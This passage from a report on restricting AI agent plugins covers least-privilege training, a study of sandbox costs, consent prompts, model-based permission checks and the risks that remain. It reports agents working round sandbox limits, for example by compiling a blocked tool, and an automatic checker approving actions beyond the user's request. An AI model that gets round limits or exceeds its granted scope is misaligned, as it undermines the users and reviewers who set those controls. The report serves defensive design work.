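In one task, a subagent had to compare two satellite images. The untrained model gave it the whole image folder and three tools, while the trained model gave it the two images, a file describing them and one tool for reading. The trained model completed all five rounds of the task, and the untrained model completed four.

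Tighter permissions and better results can therefore go together, although part of the gain in completed tasks probably came from practice at the tasks. About 40% of the larger model's file permissions were still unnecessary after training. The method also assumes that a skill describes its needs correctly, but SkillScope found thousands of skills whose instructions went beyond what they needed. If a skill claimed to need a private key, a model trained this way might grant access to it.

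### What tight limits cost

Publishers and users may object that tight limits remove what makes a plugin useful. Davidovich and colleagues measured the cost for 12 combinations of model and client on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Their strict policy removed administrator rights, made most system folders read-only and blocked all but a fixed list of web addresses. Seven tasks had no solution under this policy. The table gives success rates for the other 82:

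| Tasks | No limits | Strict policy |
|---|---|---|
| All 82 | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| 50 whose standard solution still worked | 73.8% | 71.8% |
| 32 that needed a different solution | 70.3% | 54.5% |

The objection is right for tasks whose usual method needs the blocked access. For other tasks, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. A reviewer can estimate in advance how much the proposed limits will hinder a plugin by doing its normal task by hand under them. A reviewer can also adjust the list of allowed addresses to the plugin's tasks, which the researchers deliberately didn't do, so the limits may hinder a plugin less than they hindered these agents.

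The limits also raised the average cost per task, by 16% for GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex and by 167% for Grok 4.5 in Grok Build. The researchers read 200 runs of two tasks and found that nearly all the extra cost came from agents building workarounds, such as compiling a tool they couldn't download. Nobody had told the agents about the limits, so listing them in the agent's instructions might save some of this effort. The study didn't measure how many attacks the limits would stop.

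### One approval or many

Zhu and colleagues describe four ways agents handle user consent. Some require approval before every tool call, as Claude does for MCP servers that users add themselves. Codex requires approval only before riskier actions, such as using the network. Connectors require it once, when the user links an account. Agents that people build themselves may not require it at all.

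Approving a plugin once at installation is easy, but the user can't know then what later requests will involve. A user who approves repo-assistant to get synchronized reports has also allowed it to send a report when they ask for a local summary. Repeated prompts can let the user approve the first and refuse the second, but only if they consider each prompt.

There is little evidence on whether users read permission prompts before approving them. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that users accepted about 93% of manual permission prompts. Users may have approved without reading, or most of the requests may have been reasonable. To tell which, researchers would have to include some harmful requests and count how many people refuse them.

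Too many prompts can also lead people to turn them off. Rashidi describes a review of 290 public reports of agent misuse, which found that users often had to choose between unrestricted file access and constant interruptions. MiniScope reduces the interruptions by requesting approval for a whole scope instead of each operation. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for approval on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. The simulation didn't measure how well real people would answer.

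Letting a model approve actions instead of a person doesn't clearly solve the problem. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) summarizes a stress test of one product's automatic mode. The mode approved most actions that went beyond the user's request, and many actions that changed something never reached the model that was supposed to check them. A language model supplied the test's labels, so the exact rates are uncertain.

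It is therefore better to control most actions with limits that work without prompting the user, and to save confirmation for actions that people can't undo. For the release-notes plugin, the sandbox and scopes can cover reading and drafting. Before the plugin posts, the client should show the full text and the channel's name, because the user can't check either one if the prompt only names the posting tool.

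### What remains when every limit works

Suppose the team removes the plugin's hook, runs its script in a sandbox, and gives it a bot that can read one project's bug reports and post in one channel. The plugin could still copy details of an unfixed security flaw from a bug report into the release notes. The task needs both permissions, so no limit on either one would prevent this. Zhu and colleagues state that MiniScope doesn't stop an agent from making a different call within an approved scope, or the same call with different contents.

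The plugin can also do harm without any attack. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) notes that a permitted call may rely on outdated information. For example, the release notes could list a bug as fixed after someone has reopened the report, and every permission check would still pass.

The limits also don't stop the operator of a remote server from sharing the data that the agent has to send it for the task. The team can reduce this risk by sending less, for example by leaving out bug reports marked confidential. A person who reads the draft may catch a leaked detail or a false statement, but only if they know enough to recognize it.

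*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) recommends treating access that an agent does not need as an open security finding until someone narrows the access, adds a control or accepts the risk. The team can also record access that the task needs in the same way. The record should name the person who accepted the risk and the plugin version they accepted it for, so that the team reconsiders the decision when the plugin or its task changes.
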